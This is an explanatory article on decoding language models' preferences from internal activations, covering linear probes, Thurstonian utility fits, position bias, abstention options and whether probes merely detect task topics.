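# Decoding language models' preferences and value-laden choices from internal representations

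## What does it mean to read a preference from a language model's activations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models further trained to answer as a helpful assistant. When a chatbot is offered two tasks and told to complete one, it will often pick the same one repeatedly, and it turns down some requests almost every time. Researchers call these regular leanings preferences, in a behavioural sense that leaves open whether the model feels anything. Since 2025, several groups have looked for preferences inside the network as well as in its answers. They record the numbers the model computes while it processes the description of an option, then fit a simple formula that turns those numbers into a score for how much the model favours that option. The formula often works, but it can do so for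 several reasons, and only some of them would justify the word "preference".

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a running sum. At every layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block processes the token's own vector, and both add their results to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

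Here, an activation is the vector at one token and one layer. This vector has 4,096 entries in the 32-layer model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B, one of two models studied in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026). A single entry seldom means much by itself. The usual hypothesis is that a property such as positive sentiment corresponds to a direction, a pattern across all the entries that can be present to a greater or lesser degree.

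Researchers have to choose which token and layer to read. A token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token of a prompt has access to the whole input. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a study of how models choose between tasks, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) therefore use the activation at the marker that closes the user's message. They select the exact position and layer for each model on data set aside for the purpose.

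### The linear probe

A linear probe turns an activation x into a single number:

score = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and w·x is the sum of those entries, each multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that such probes do not affect the training of the model they measure. Fitting a probe changes only w and b.

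To fit a probe, a researcher collects examples, often a few hundred or a few thousand. Each example pairs an activation with a known answer, such as a number for how strongly the model tends to pick that option. A standard algorithm then finds the w and b that produce scores closest to the known answers, usually with a penalty on large weights.

Suppose a model had activations of only three numbers, and fitting had produced w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) and b = 0.2. The model processes two task descriptions, one at a time. For "write a limerick about a lighthouse" the activation at the last token is (1.5, 0.4, −1.0). For "reformat 200 postal addresses" it is (0.5, 1.2, 2.0). The scores are:

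- limerick: 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−1.0) + 0.2 = 1.1
- addresses: 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.2 = 0.2

The limerick scores higher, so the probe predicts that the model will choose it when offered both tasks. If the probe comes from a logistic regression on choices, the gap of 0.9 also gives the probability of that choice, about 0.71. Each score depends on one option alone, and the scores are then compared by subtraction, which cancels the constant b.

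Given enough freedom, a probe more powerful than a linear one could compute the answer itself from raw facts about the text, so its success would reveal little about what the model had already worked out. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* gives this as the reason for preferring linear probes, which test for information that is explicit in the activation. A more complex probe may also find information that is only recoverable through further computation.

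Even a linear probe can memorise answers, though. With 4,096 weights, it can exactly match almost any set of answers, even random ones, on 4,000 examples. A good fit on the examples that produced w is therefore worthless as evidence, so researchers test the probe on held-out examples. Gilg and colleagues fit their probe on 4,000 tasks, use another 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights, and keep a separate 1,000 for testing. Belinkov (2021) describes a further check in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method: researchers scramble the answers, fit the probe again, and attribute whatever accuracy remains to memorisation.

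A probe's test accuracy can be inflated when data leaks between the fitting and test sets. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) fitted a probe to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, and an early version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy. The data had two rows for each pair of replies: the difference between their activations, and the same difference with its sign reversed. Kirin had split the data by row, so the test set contained sign-reversed copies of rows in the fitting set. After Kirin kept both rows of each pair in the same set and fixed a separate error in truncating long conversations, accuracy fell to 61.5%.

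Studies in this area often use two measures of a probe's success. Correlation (Pearson's r) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the probe's scores rise and fall with the true values across all options. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the option the model chose has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. A probe can have a high correlation but do poorly on close pairs, which lowers its pairwise accuracy. This can happen if the probe does little more than tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

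Neither measure shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov counts this among the main limitations of the method, because the probe and the model are separate and information can be present in an activation without contributing to the output. Researchers address this problem by steering, which means adding some multiple of a direction such as w to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behavior changes. In the toy example, adding 2w to the activation for the postal addresses raises its score from 0.2 to 2.0, well above the limerick's. Arithmetic guarantees that increase for any w, but if the model now chooses the addresses, that is evidence that the direction plays some part in the choice. Ferrando and colleagues cite a successful case from outside the study of preferences, in which subtracting a sentiment direction was enough to make a model write text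 of the opposite sentiment.

### Utilities, choices and moral judgments

The formula is indifferent to what the known answers are, and probes that go by similar names can have quite different targets.

A utility is a number that summarises many comparisons. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) show a language model pairs of outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and ask which it would prefer. They then compute one utility per outcome by fitting the answers with a Thurstonian model, a statistical model of noisy choice. Their probes predict these utilities from the language model's activations for single outcomes. A choice between two options is one decision in one context, and it may depend on the order of the options or the wording of the question. Averaging over many comparisons is meant to remove these effects, so a probe can predict utilities well and still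 fail to predict particular choices.

It also matters what the model was choosing. Mazeika and colleagues mostly measure stated preferences, where the model names the outcome it prefers and its answer has no consequences. Gilg and colleagues make the model pick which of two tasks to complete, which is closer to what economists call a revealed preference.

A moral judgment also differs from a preference. A model may strongly prefer one of two tasks that raise no moral issue, and it may describe an act as wrong but carry it out when told to. Moral judgment is also harder to isolate. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) give the example of the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. The sentence has a moral subject, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct (as a sentence about bad manners would), and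 contains the word "morally". A probe trained on such sentences could be responding to any of these features.

Some probes are trained on human judgments rather than the model's own. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) fits probes to a ten-number profile of how people categorise a text morally. The best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached an R² of 0.26, so the probe accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the human profiles. Concerns about care and harm were the easiest to recover, at 0.34. These figures measure how well a probe can recover human moral categories from a model's activations, not what the model itself would condemn. The low values are also only weak evidence that the activations lack this information, because a failed probe shows only that a property is not linearly decodable at the place where the researcher looked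 (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

### What the model picks and what people prefer

Work on preferences also has to distinguish what a language model prefers from what it has learned about people's preferences. A model can represent that most readers would find one summary clearer than another without being inclined to produce the clearer one, just as a waiter can know which dish customers like best and order something else. Mazeika and colleagues make a related distinction between a chatbot's own values and reward models, which are scoring systems that developers train on human ratings and use to shape the chatbot.

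Probes for human preference are useful because developers often use language models to judge text. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) put two texts in a prompt with a question such as which is more coherent. They complete the answer once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2", and record the activation at the last token each time. Subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what the two prompts share, and a linear probe on the difference predicts which text human raters preferred. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, the probes reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of about 0.8. The human judges agreed with one another about 80% of the time, which leaves limited room for improvement.

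Some of their probes needed no human labels. These probes used the direction along which the differences varied most to judge answers, and did better than asking the model directly in all but one of the cases tested. With Llama 3.1 70B, a direction found on news summaries also identified the sensible endings of short stories, with an F1 of 0.99. Because it transfers so well, this direction seems to be a general signal that an answer is right, which is useful knowledge but quite different from the model wanting something.

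Kirin got weaker results than Maiya, using a small model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, that runs its stack of layers four times for each token. The model processed conversations from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the better of two replies, but it was not asked which reply was better. Accuracy on held-out pairs was 61.5%, which is a real but weak signal, given that always picking the longer reply gets 51.8%. A small nonlinear network reached 64.9%. The prompt may explain part of the gap between these results and Maiya's, because a model that has just had to compare two texts is probably computing the answer, but the models and the data also differ.

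An earlier version of Kirin's paper argued that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, but the current version establishes that a linear probe cannot test this. As in the toy example, scoring the difference between two activations gives the same result as scoring each one separately and subtracting. A linear probe's ability to predict choices between options is therefore no evidence that the model compares them in the same way.

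### Three readings of a successful probe

A probe that predicts a model's own choices on held-out options could be detecting different things. Gilg and colleagues distinguish a descriptive property of an object from an evaluative representation, an internal signal of how favourable the object is to the model in its current context. For example, a model may represent an ice cream as cold or as good. The context can include a persona, which is a character the model is playing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many kinds of characters during its initial training, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. A favourable signal might therefore belong to whichever persona is active or to the underlying model.

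A model might ordinarily avoid a request to write a phishing email, but start choosing it over harmless tasks when an instruction to play a villain comes before it. The wording of the request is the same in both cases.

If the probe reads a descriptive feature, such as the email's topic, its score should stay low, because the email is still about fraud when the villain reads it. Such a probe would have predicted the Assistant's choices well because the Assistant's likes and dislikes follow topics closely, but it would be wrong about the villain's choice. If the probe reads the active persona's evaluation, the score should rise with the villain's choices. If it reads a value that stays with the model across contexts, the score should again stay low, even while the villain picks the email. This last possibility fits what Gilg and colleagues call the "Shoggoth" picture, in which all personas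 are masks on a single underlying agent.

A score that stays constant across personas could thus come from either a topic detector or a deep, stable value, and changing the persona alone cannot distinguish them. A topic detector, however, should do worse on topics missing from its fitting data, and a probe on a separate text-embedding model, which has access only to the text's content, should do about as well as it does. Steering upward along a stable value should also move the villain and the Assistant toward the same things, whereas steering upward along a persona's evaluation should move each further toward what it already prefers.

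A change in the probe's score does not settle whether it reads a preference either. The instruction to play a villain is part of the text, and the activation at the last token reflects it, so a probe could respond to the combination of villainous talk and a harmful request with no evaluation involved. Gilg and colleagues concede that their tests do not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed, which is one reason to run the text-embedding comparison on the whole conversation as well as on the bare task. Maiya and colleagues warn of a similar problem with probes for knowledge, where prompts that cast the model as, say, a smart professor can significantly affect what the probes pick up.

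The three readings can each be partly true. A weighted sum over thousands of entries may combine a lot of information about topic with some about evaluation. If the phishing email scores −3 for the Assistant and 0 for the villain, the probe has tracked some change. To tell whether it has tracked all of the change in preferences or only half, we would have to measure the model's choices again under each persona.

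## How are a model's choices turned into utilities, and are those choices stable?

A probe that predicts a model's utilities is trained on labels that are estimates. Researchers compute them from the model's answers to thousands of questions of the form "A or B?" If those answers depend mostly on the order of the options or the wording of the question, the probe may match its labels closely and still reveal little about what the model favours.

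### From answers to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues start from a list of 500 outcomes, each a short sentence. Some concern the model ("You receive a kayak") and others the world ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%"). The model sees two outcomes, labeled A and B, and must answer the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" with only the letter. It answers ten times, then ten more times with the two outcomes swapped. Its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, is set to 1, so repeated answers can differ. If the model picks the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, its recorded preference for the kayak is 0.8.

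Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. By default, Mazeika and colleagues use about 9,000 and choose most of them adaptively. They start with random pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit a first set of utilities. Then they ask about pairs of outcomes that have similar utilities and few comparisons so far, and fit again. A pair with an obvious answer, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, would add little information. For the same number of questions, choosing pairs this way gives more accurate utilities than choosing them at random.

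The Thurstonian model that they fit to these answers gives each outcome x a normally distributed utility with mean μx and standard deviation σx. For every comparison the statistical model draws one value per outcome, independently, and the larger value wins. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose μ is 0.9 for a kayak and 0.3 for a coffee mug, and σ is 0.5 for both. The numerator is 0.6, the denominator is √0.5 or about 0.71, and the ratio is about 0.85. Φ(0.85) is about 0.80, which is the predicted probability of choosing the kayak over the mug. If both σ were 1, the same means would give a probability of only 0.66. To fit the utilities, an algorithm starts from the recorded probabilities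 and adjusts every μ and σ until the predicted probabilities match them as closely as possible.

The answers determine these numbers only up to shift and scale. Adding 5 to every μ leaves the differences unchanged, and doubling every μ and σ doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Mazeika and colleagues note that shifting or rescaling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it describes. A utility of zero therefore doesn't mark the point where good outcomes turn bad, and an outcome at 2 isn't twice as good as an outcome at 1. One gap between utilities can still be twice as large as another, but that comparison depends on the assumption of normal noise, because a ranking alone doesn't determine the relative sizes of the gaps. The choice of shift and scale doesn't matter for a probe, because its fitted weights and constant b adjust to match.

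### How well one ranking fits a model's choices

Fitted utilities, like probes, need to be tested on held-out data. Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fitted to the choices of GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, predicted its preferred option in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for utilities fitted to coin flips. Across 23 models, this accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark (the correlation was 0.76). More capable models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so no assignment of utilities can fit all three choices. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle in a randomly drawn triple of options fell below 1%.

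The result has held up on newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

These figures count only which option the model chose more often. A pair split 11 answers to 9 counts as much as one split 20 to 0, so utilities can score well while getting the strength of preferences wrong.

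Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, also test whether the strengths of a model's choices fit a single ranking. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair from sets of 50 items: jokes (which is funnier), people in the path of a runaway car (whom to sacrifice), cities (which is larger) and isotopes (which has the longer half-life). Suppose a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time. If it has a single ranking, with the same amount of noise on every item, it must pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. For nearly every model and task, the choices violated this rule by more than sampling error could explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive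 rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues' test does not rule out Mazeika's Thurstonian model, though they treat it as doing so. Their rule assumes equal noise on every item, whereas the formula above gives each outcome its own σ. For example, suppose X, Y and Z have μ of 1.2, 1.0 and 0, and σ of 2, 0.2 and 0.2. X then beats Y 54% of the time, Y beats Z almost always, and X beats Z only 72% of the time, which breaks the rule even though μ gives a single ranking. Cycles are stronger evidence against the model, because the outcome with the higher μ wins more than half the time whatever the σs are. No fit could therefore reproduce the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

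Their own explanation is that a model behaves as if it had several rankings and used one of them for each answer. Mixtures of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although in simulations the method became less reliable once there were five. The method also found 4.9 rankings in OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which have one correct ranking and don't involve values. Patchy knowledge can therefore probably produce the same pattern, and several rankings need not mean competing value systems. If a model mixes several rankings, the utility used as a probe's label is an average that may match none of them.

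### Reading utilities from the logits

Sampling twenty answers per pair is a roundabout way to estimate a probability that the model has already computed. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the standard rule for turning logits into probabilities is identical to the conditional logit, a model of choice that the economist Daniel McFadden set out in the 1970s. When the answer is a single token, the odds are:

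P(A) / P(B) = exp((uA − uB) / τ)

Here uA and uB are the logits of the two letters and τ is the temperature. This is a random utility model like Thurstone's, but with Gumbel noise instead of normal noise. Economists who study people have to infer the u's from choices, but anyone with access to a language model's logits can read them directly after running the model once. At temperature 1, a gap of 1.39 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, as in the kayak example. At temperature 0.5, the same gap gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

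The equivalence is exact, but it holds for any single-token answer, including the answer to an arithmetic problem. Each logit also belongs to a letter in one particular prompt, not to the option that letter stands for. Whether the letters' scores behave like utilities of the options therefore has to be tested. Buchanan and Foster tested this on twelve models with choices between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%.

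All twelve models always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were transitive in at least 95% of the scored triples, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku at 86%. They did much worse when the options changed in ways that should not matter. When both letters stood for the same investment, each should have received equal probability, but nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on an index that runs from 0 (all probability on one letter) to 1 (an even split). Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between the original two. On the index for this test, 1 means no change and 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B.

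Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ordering of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. They regard the position bias as economically harmless, since it determines the choice only when the options are practically the same. It is less harmless for probes, because a probe fitted to utilities learns from the size of the gaps between them as well as their direction.

### Does always picking "A" mean indifference?

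Mazeika and colleagues also found position effects, but they infer that GPT-4o picks A in both orders when it is indifferent and has to answer. When it chooses between $3,000 and a car, it picks whichever is labeled A. It takes the money in both orders when the amount is $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount is $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns choosing A both times into a 50–50 preference, and across many models this averaging made the utilities markedly better at predicting held-out choices.

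The car example is good evidence because the position effect appears where the two options ought to be about equal. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 30 models that chose between a short-term and a long-term option. For most model families, order mattered most over a middle range of time horizons. The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that a choice that flips with the order is a response to surface form and not a preference. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because a model that is indifferent between two options has no preference to express.

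However, averaging can hide a mild preference that is visible in the logits. Suppose the logits favour the letter A by 6 and option X by 1. When X is labelled A, the gap is 7 in favour of A and the model picks X 99.9% of the time. When X is labelled B, the gap is 5 in favour of A and the model picks X 0.7% of the time. The average is 50.3%, which looks like indifference. Buchanan and Foster instead take half the difference between the two gaps, which cancels the bias towards A and recovers the preference of 1. Without that bias, the model would choose X 73% of the time. Twenty sampled answers will rarely reveal this preference, because the model almost always answers A.

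To test whether wording affects the utilities, Mazeika and colleagues recomputed them with the questions in seven languages, with typos and altered punctuation, with different phrasings, with option labels such as Red and Blue, and after unrelated software-engineering text. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models they checked.

### Letting the model decline to choose

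None of those variations gave the model a way to abstain. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that adding one can change the result. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's utilities implied trading roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. The four-point scale forced it to lean one way or the other, and it ranked the countries unequally. The five-point scale included "No preference" in the middle, which GPT-4o chose every time, so all 11 countries tied.

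Even so, the original ranking is not purely an artefact. If GPT-4o had simply been indifferent, forced comparisons in both orders should have averaged out to a tie, but it consistently favoured some options over others. The Thurstonian model cannot determine how much this tendency matters, because it measures the strength of a preference by its consistency. A trivial tie-breaker that wins 95 times in 100 gets the same gap, relative to the noise, as a firm conviction that wins equally often. The neutral answer is also ambiguous. A chatbot may have learned to call all lives equal whatever its other choices imply, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

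Khan and colleagues also varied the format for five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asked for a number instead of the full answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, either change often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in human responses. In another test, the models judged pairs of cover letters in contrasting cultural styles. Asking for reasons before the rating shifted the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. These results look much less stable than Mazeika's, perhaps partly because they are averages of ratings, while Mazeika used fitted utilities and thousands of varied comparisons.

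### Stated and revealed preferences

A model's answers to a questionnaire can also differ from its choices in concrete cases. Gu, Wang and Han (*Alignment Revisited*, 2025) wrote 23 general questions about principles and paired each with specific situations in which the principle favours one option. They compared how often a model endorsed the principle with how often it chose accordingly. The two rates differed by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 1 would be a complete reversal.

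Some of this gap comes from the questions, which pair a general principle with a specific situation. One general question asks whether people put looks above money when they choose a partner. In the matching situation, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and must say which of two women he likes. A model can answer the first as a claim about people and the second as Peter without contradicting itself. Another general question is about sacrificing one life to save five, but in its matching situation a car must hit two people to spare five. Someone who weighs numbers of lives could reasonably hesitate more over the second. A third asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then has the model complete sentences about a nurse and an engineer. This pair is a fairer test, but the model must answer "she" or "he", so it can't follow the principle by choosing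 a neutral word.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of restriction matters. For 24 models, they ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When both sets of choices were forced, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when they allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as answers to the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking, which suggests that weak leanings had added noise to the ranking from abstract comparisons. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers as well, many models gave so many that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

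Mahajan and colleagues tried putting a model's stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This did not reliably improve the correlation between the stated ranking and the model's choices, and for the Claude models the correlation fell. The dilemmas are hypothetical, as are the situations that Gu and colleagues wrote, so the word "revealed" fits these preferences less well than it fits the task choices that Gilg and colleagues studied.

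### What a coherent ranking shows about values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude from their fits that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Their results rule out the sceptical view that the answers are random or a collection of unrelated quirks, but they establish little more. A language model that had learned the populations of 50 cities would compare their sizes without a single cycle, and a Thurstonian model would fit its answers almost perfectly, yet the "utilities" would be estimates of population. Similarly, a language model could answer the outcome questions by judging which outcome most people would welcome, or which one a helpful assistant ought to name. Its choices would be coherent in either case, and would become more coherent with scale, since larger models have learned more about what people welcome.

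A model whose answers vary may still have stable preferences. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and found that the answers fluctuate around a stable centre. They define a model's values as the latent, stable preference structure in its judgments across contexts, and by that definition the models have values. This conclusion depends largely on the definition, because a fixed habit of giving agreeable answers would also have a stable centre. They also report that about half of a representative set of models vary less than the population of any country does. But this compares one system's repeated answers with the answers of many different people, and a single person would presumably vary less than a country too.

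Utility theory requires only consistent choices, so a model can have a utility function in the technical sense whether or not it values anything. Evidence that it does value something has to come from outside the questionnaire, for instance from whether the model acts on its ranking when nobody asks it to compare outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fits utilities accurately but reports a gap between those utilities and behavior.

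## How accurately can utilities be read, and does the probe do more than recognise the topic?

Early evidence that networks might contain a readable scale of value came from text-embedding models, which represent the meaning of a passage as a single vector. Researchers took pairs of everyday scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurt the gums. They embedded each pair in both orders, subtracted one vector from the other, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. In OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, that direction alone identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.7% of test pairs. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6% after training on about 14,000 labelled pairs.

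A text-embedding model makes no choices, so a scale like this reflects what the model has learned about people. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023) studied the preferences of language models themselves. Its probe computed a score for each item from the activation for a single word. It then used the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability of choosing one item over the other, by the same logistic rule as in the limerick example.

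Mazeika and colleagues did something similar for whole outcomes. Their ordinary utility fit estimates a separate mean and variance for each of the 500 outcomes. In the probe version, a linear formula computes each mean and variance from the activation for that outcome, and fitting adjusts the formula's weights to make the predicted choices match the language model's. They tested three Llama models. The probe predicted test choices hardly better than chance at 1 billion parameters, but its accuracy approached that of the ordinary fit at 70 billion.

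They take this as evidence that larger models represent utilities internally. The failure at 1 billion parameters is hard to interpret, because small models choose less coherently, which leaves little of a ranking for any probe to recover. The success at 70 billion may reflect memorisation. The direct fit can only score outcomes it has already seen compared, so the test pairs presumably combine familiar outcomes in new ways, and a probe with 8,192 weights could memorise a value for each of 500 outcomes. Even without memorising, the probe might just recognise that an asteroid impact is bad for everyone, which is weak evidence about the model's own ranking.

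### From 6,000 tasks to a score

Gilg and colleagues test their probe on tasks not used to fit it. They draw 6,000 tasks from five public datasets: WildChat (real messages to ChatGPT), Alpaca (short instructions), MATH (competition problems), BailBench (harmful requests that tend to provoke refusals) and STRESS-TEST (prompts that set values against each other). They estimate one utility per task by fitting a Thurstonian model to the language model's choices between pairs of these tasks.

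The activations come from a separate run in which the model receives each task alone. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, Gilg and colleagues use the activations at the marker that closes the user's message. For Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba, they use those at the last token before the reply begins. On Gemma, the exact position at the boundary between message and reply changes the correlation by less than 0.01, but averaging over all the tokens of the task gives a visibly worse probe.

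Gemma's activations have 5,376 entries, more than the 4,000 tasks in the fitting set, so the penalty on large weights is essential. Ridge regression applies it by choosing the w and b that minimise

Σ (uᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

where uᵢ is the utility of task i and xᵢ is its activation. The first term measures the errors and the second is the penalty, so a large weight survives only if it reduces the errors by enough to pay for itself. The 1,000 tasks that Gilg and colleagues reserve for tuning determine α, and its exact value turns out to matter little: at layer 32 of Gemma, values of 1,000, 4,642 and 21,544 gave correlations of 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862.

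On the final 1,000 tasks, the correlation between probe scores and utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. The probe therefore accounts for about 75% and 89% of the variation in utilities (the squares of the correlations).

Noise in the measured utilities limits how high a probe can score. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier post on the same project, reports that Gemma's utilities correlated at 0.94 when the whole measurement was rerun with different random seeds. If the noise in each run is independent, even a perfect readout would correlate with the noisy utilities at only about √0.94, or 0.97. The probe in that post, fitted on 10,000 tasks, reached 0.86. It also predicted which of two tasks Gemma would choose 77% of the time, against a ceiling of about 87%, because the utilities themselves do not reproduce every choice. The same procedure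 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave a correlation of 0.915, so the accuracy is not specific to Gemma.

### How well could a topic detector do?

Gemma strongly prefers maths and fiction, and strongly avoids harmful requests. One of its least favourite tasks is a question about bribing disgruntled employees to leak information. A probe could therefore predict Gemma's preferences well by learning only to recognise the topic, such as whether a task is a maths problem.

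A probe that recognises only the topic could still predict utilities very well. Suppose three equally common topics have average utilities of 1 for maths, 0.5 for fiction and −1.5 for harmful requests, and utilities within each topic have a standard deviation of 0.5. The probe would predict the topic's average for every task. The variance of those averages is 1.17 and the total variance is 1.42, so the correlation between predicted and actual utilities is √(1.17/1.42), or about 0.91.

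This probe cannot predict which of two maths problems the model would rather solve, or order any other pair from the same topic better than chance. It still orders about 78% of all pairs correctly, because most pairs cross topics and most of those are easy. The numbers are invented, but they are close to the real probe's scores. A high correlation on held-out tasks from familiar topics therefore does little to answer the objection that the probe only recognises the topic.

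### Leaving out a topic or a dataset

Testing the probe on a topic left out of its fitting data can show whether it does more than recognise topics. Gilg and colleagues had a language model sort the tasks into 14 topics. They fitted the probe on 13, used it to score the tasks in the fourteenth, and repeated this with each topic held out in turn. When maths is held out, a "math problem" feature doesn't vary across the fitting set in a way that would give it a weight, so the probe can't rely on that feature to score maths tasks highly.

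When the probes were tested on topics left out of their training, the correlation fell from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen. These small losses rule out the simplest version of the objection, that the probe only recognises the topic and looks up a value for it. Qwen's correlation fell about twice as much as Gemma's, so some of its advantage on familiar topics apparently came from features that do not carry over to new ones.

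The test is less strict than it sounds because the fitting set can include topics similar to the one left out. A probe fitted without tasks labelled "harmful request" may still have been fitted on many labelled "security and legal" or "model manipulation", which use much of the same vocabulary and are nearly as unpopular. The labels are also imperfect. In a check on 2,822 tasks, two classifiers agreed on the main topic 88.2% of the time, so a few tasks from the omitted topic probably remained in the fitting set under another label.

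Gilg and colleagues also pool the predictions for all 14 topics before computing the correlation, so differences between topics still affect the result. A probe that placed each unseen topic at roughly the right level would do well, even if it could not rank the tasks within a topic. Averaging the 14 separate correlations would be a harder test, because each would depend only on differences within a single topic.

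A probe might also learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from, because each of the five has its own style. MATH problems use mathematical notation, for example, and WildChat messages are full of typos and half-finished thoughts. To guard against this, Gilg and colleagues refit the probe with one dataset left out at a time, and the probe fitted without STRESS-TEST, for example, still performed well. But here too the datasets overlap in content. BailBench and STRESS-TEST both contain requests that a cautious assistant would rather avoid, so a probe fitted without one can learn much the same thing from the other.

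On GPT-OSS-120B, the probe did badly on safety-related topics, but it did better on them when they were left out of the fitting set. Poor generalisation would have produced the opposite pattern. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* attributes the result to the labels. The model refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests, which probably distorted their utilities, so fitting on them added noise. Researchers may therefore measure preferences least accurately on the topics where they are easiest to guess from the text.

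### What the text alone predicts

Researchers also compare the probe with a text-encoder baseline, which is a linear probe fitted to predict the same utilities from a text-embedding model's embedding of each task. A probe that only detected the topic should not beat this baseline.

The answer depends heavily on the encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* first used a very small one, with 22 million parameters, and compared three correlations on unseen topics:

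| Source of the vectors | Correlation on unseen topics |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B after chat training | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-27B before chat training | 0.63 |
| Small text encoder | 0.35 |

Well over half of the gap between 0.82 and 0.35 came from a difference in how well the two models represent text. One has 27 billion parameters and the other 22 million, so the larger model might score higher because it captures descriptive features that the small encoder misses. When the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B replaced the small encoder, the baseline rose almost to the level of Gemma before chat training.

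The current version of the paper uses the larger encoder throughout. Gilg and colleagues find that their probe still beats it for both Gemma and Qwen, in correlation and in pairwise accuracy. The probe's lead grows on unseen topics, which is the more informative result because an encoder that relies on topic should perform worst when the topic is new.

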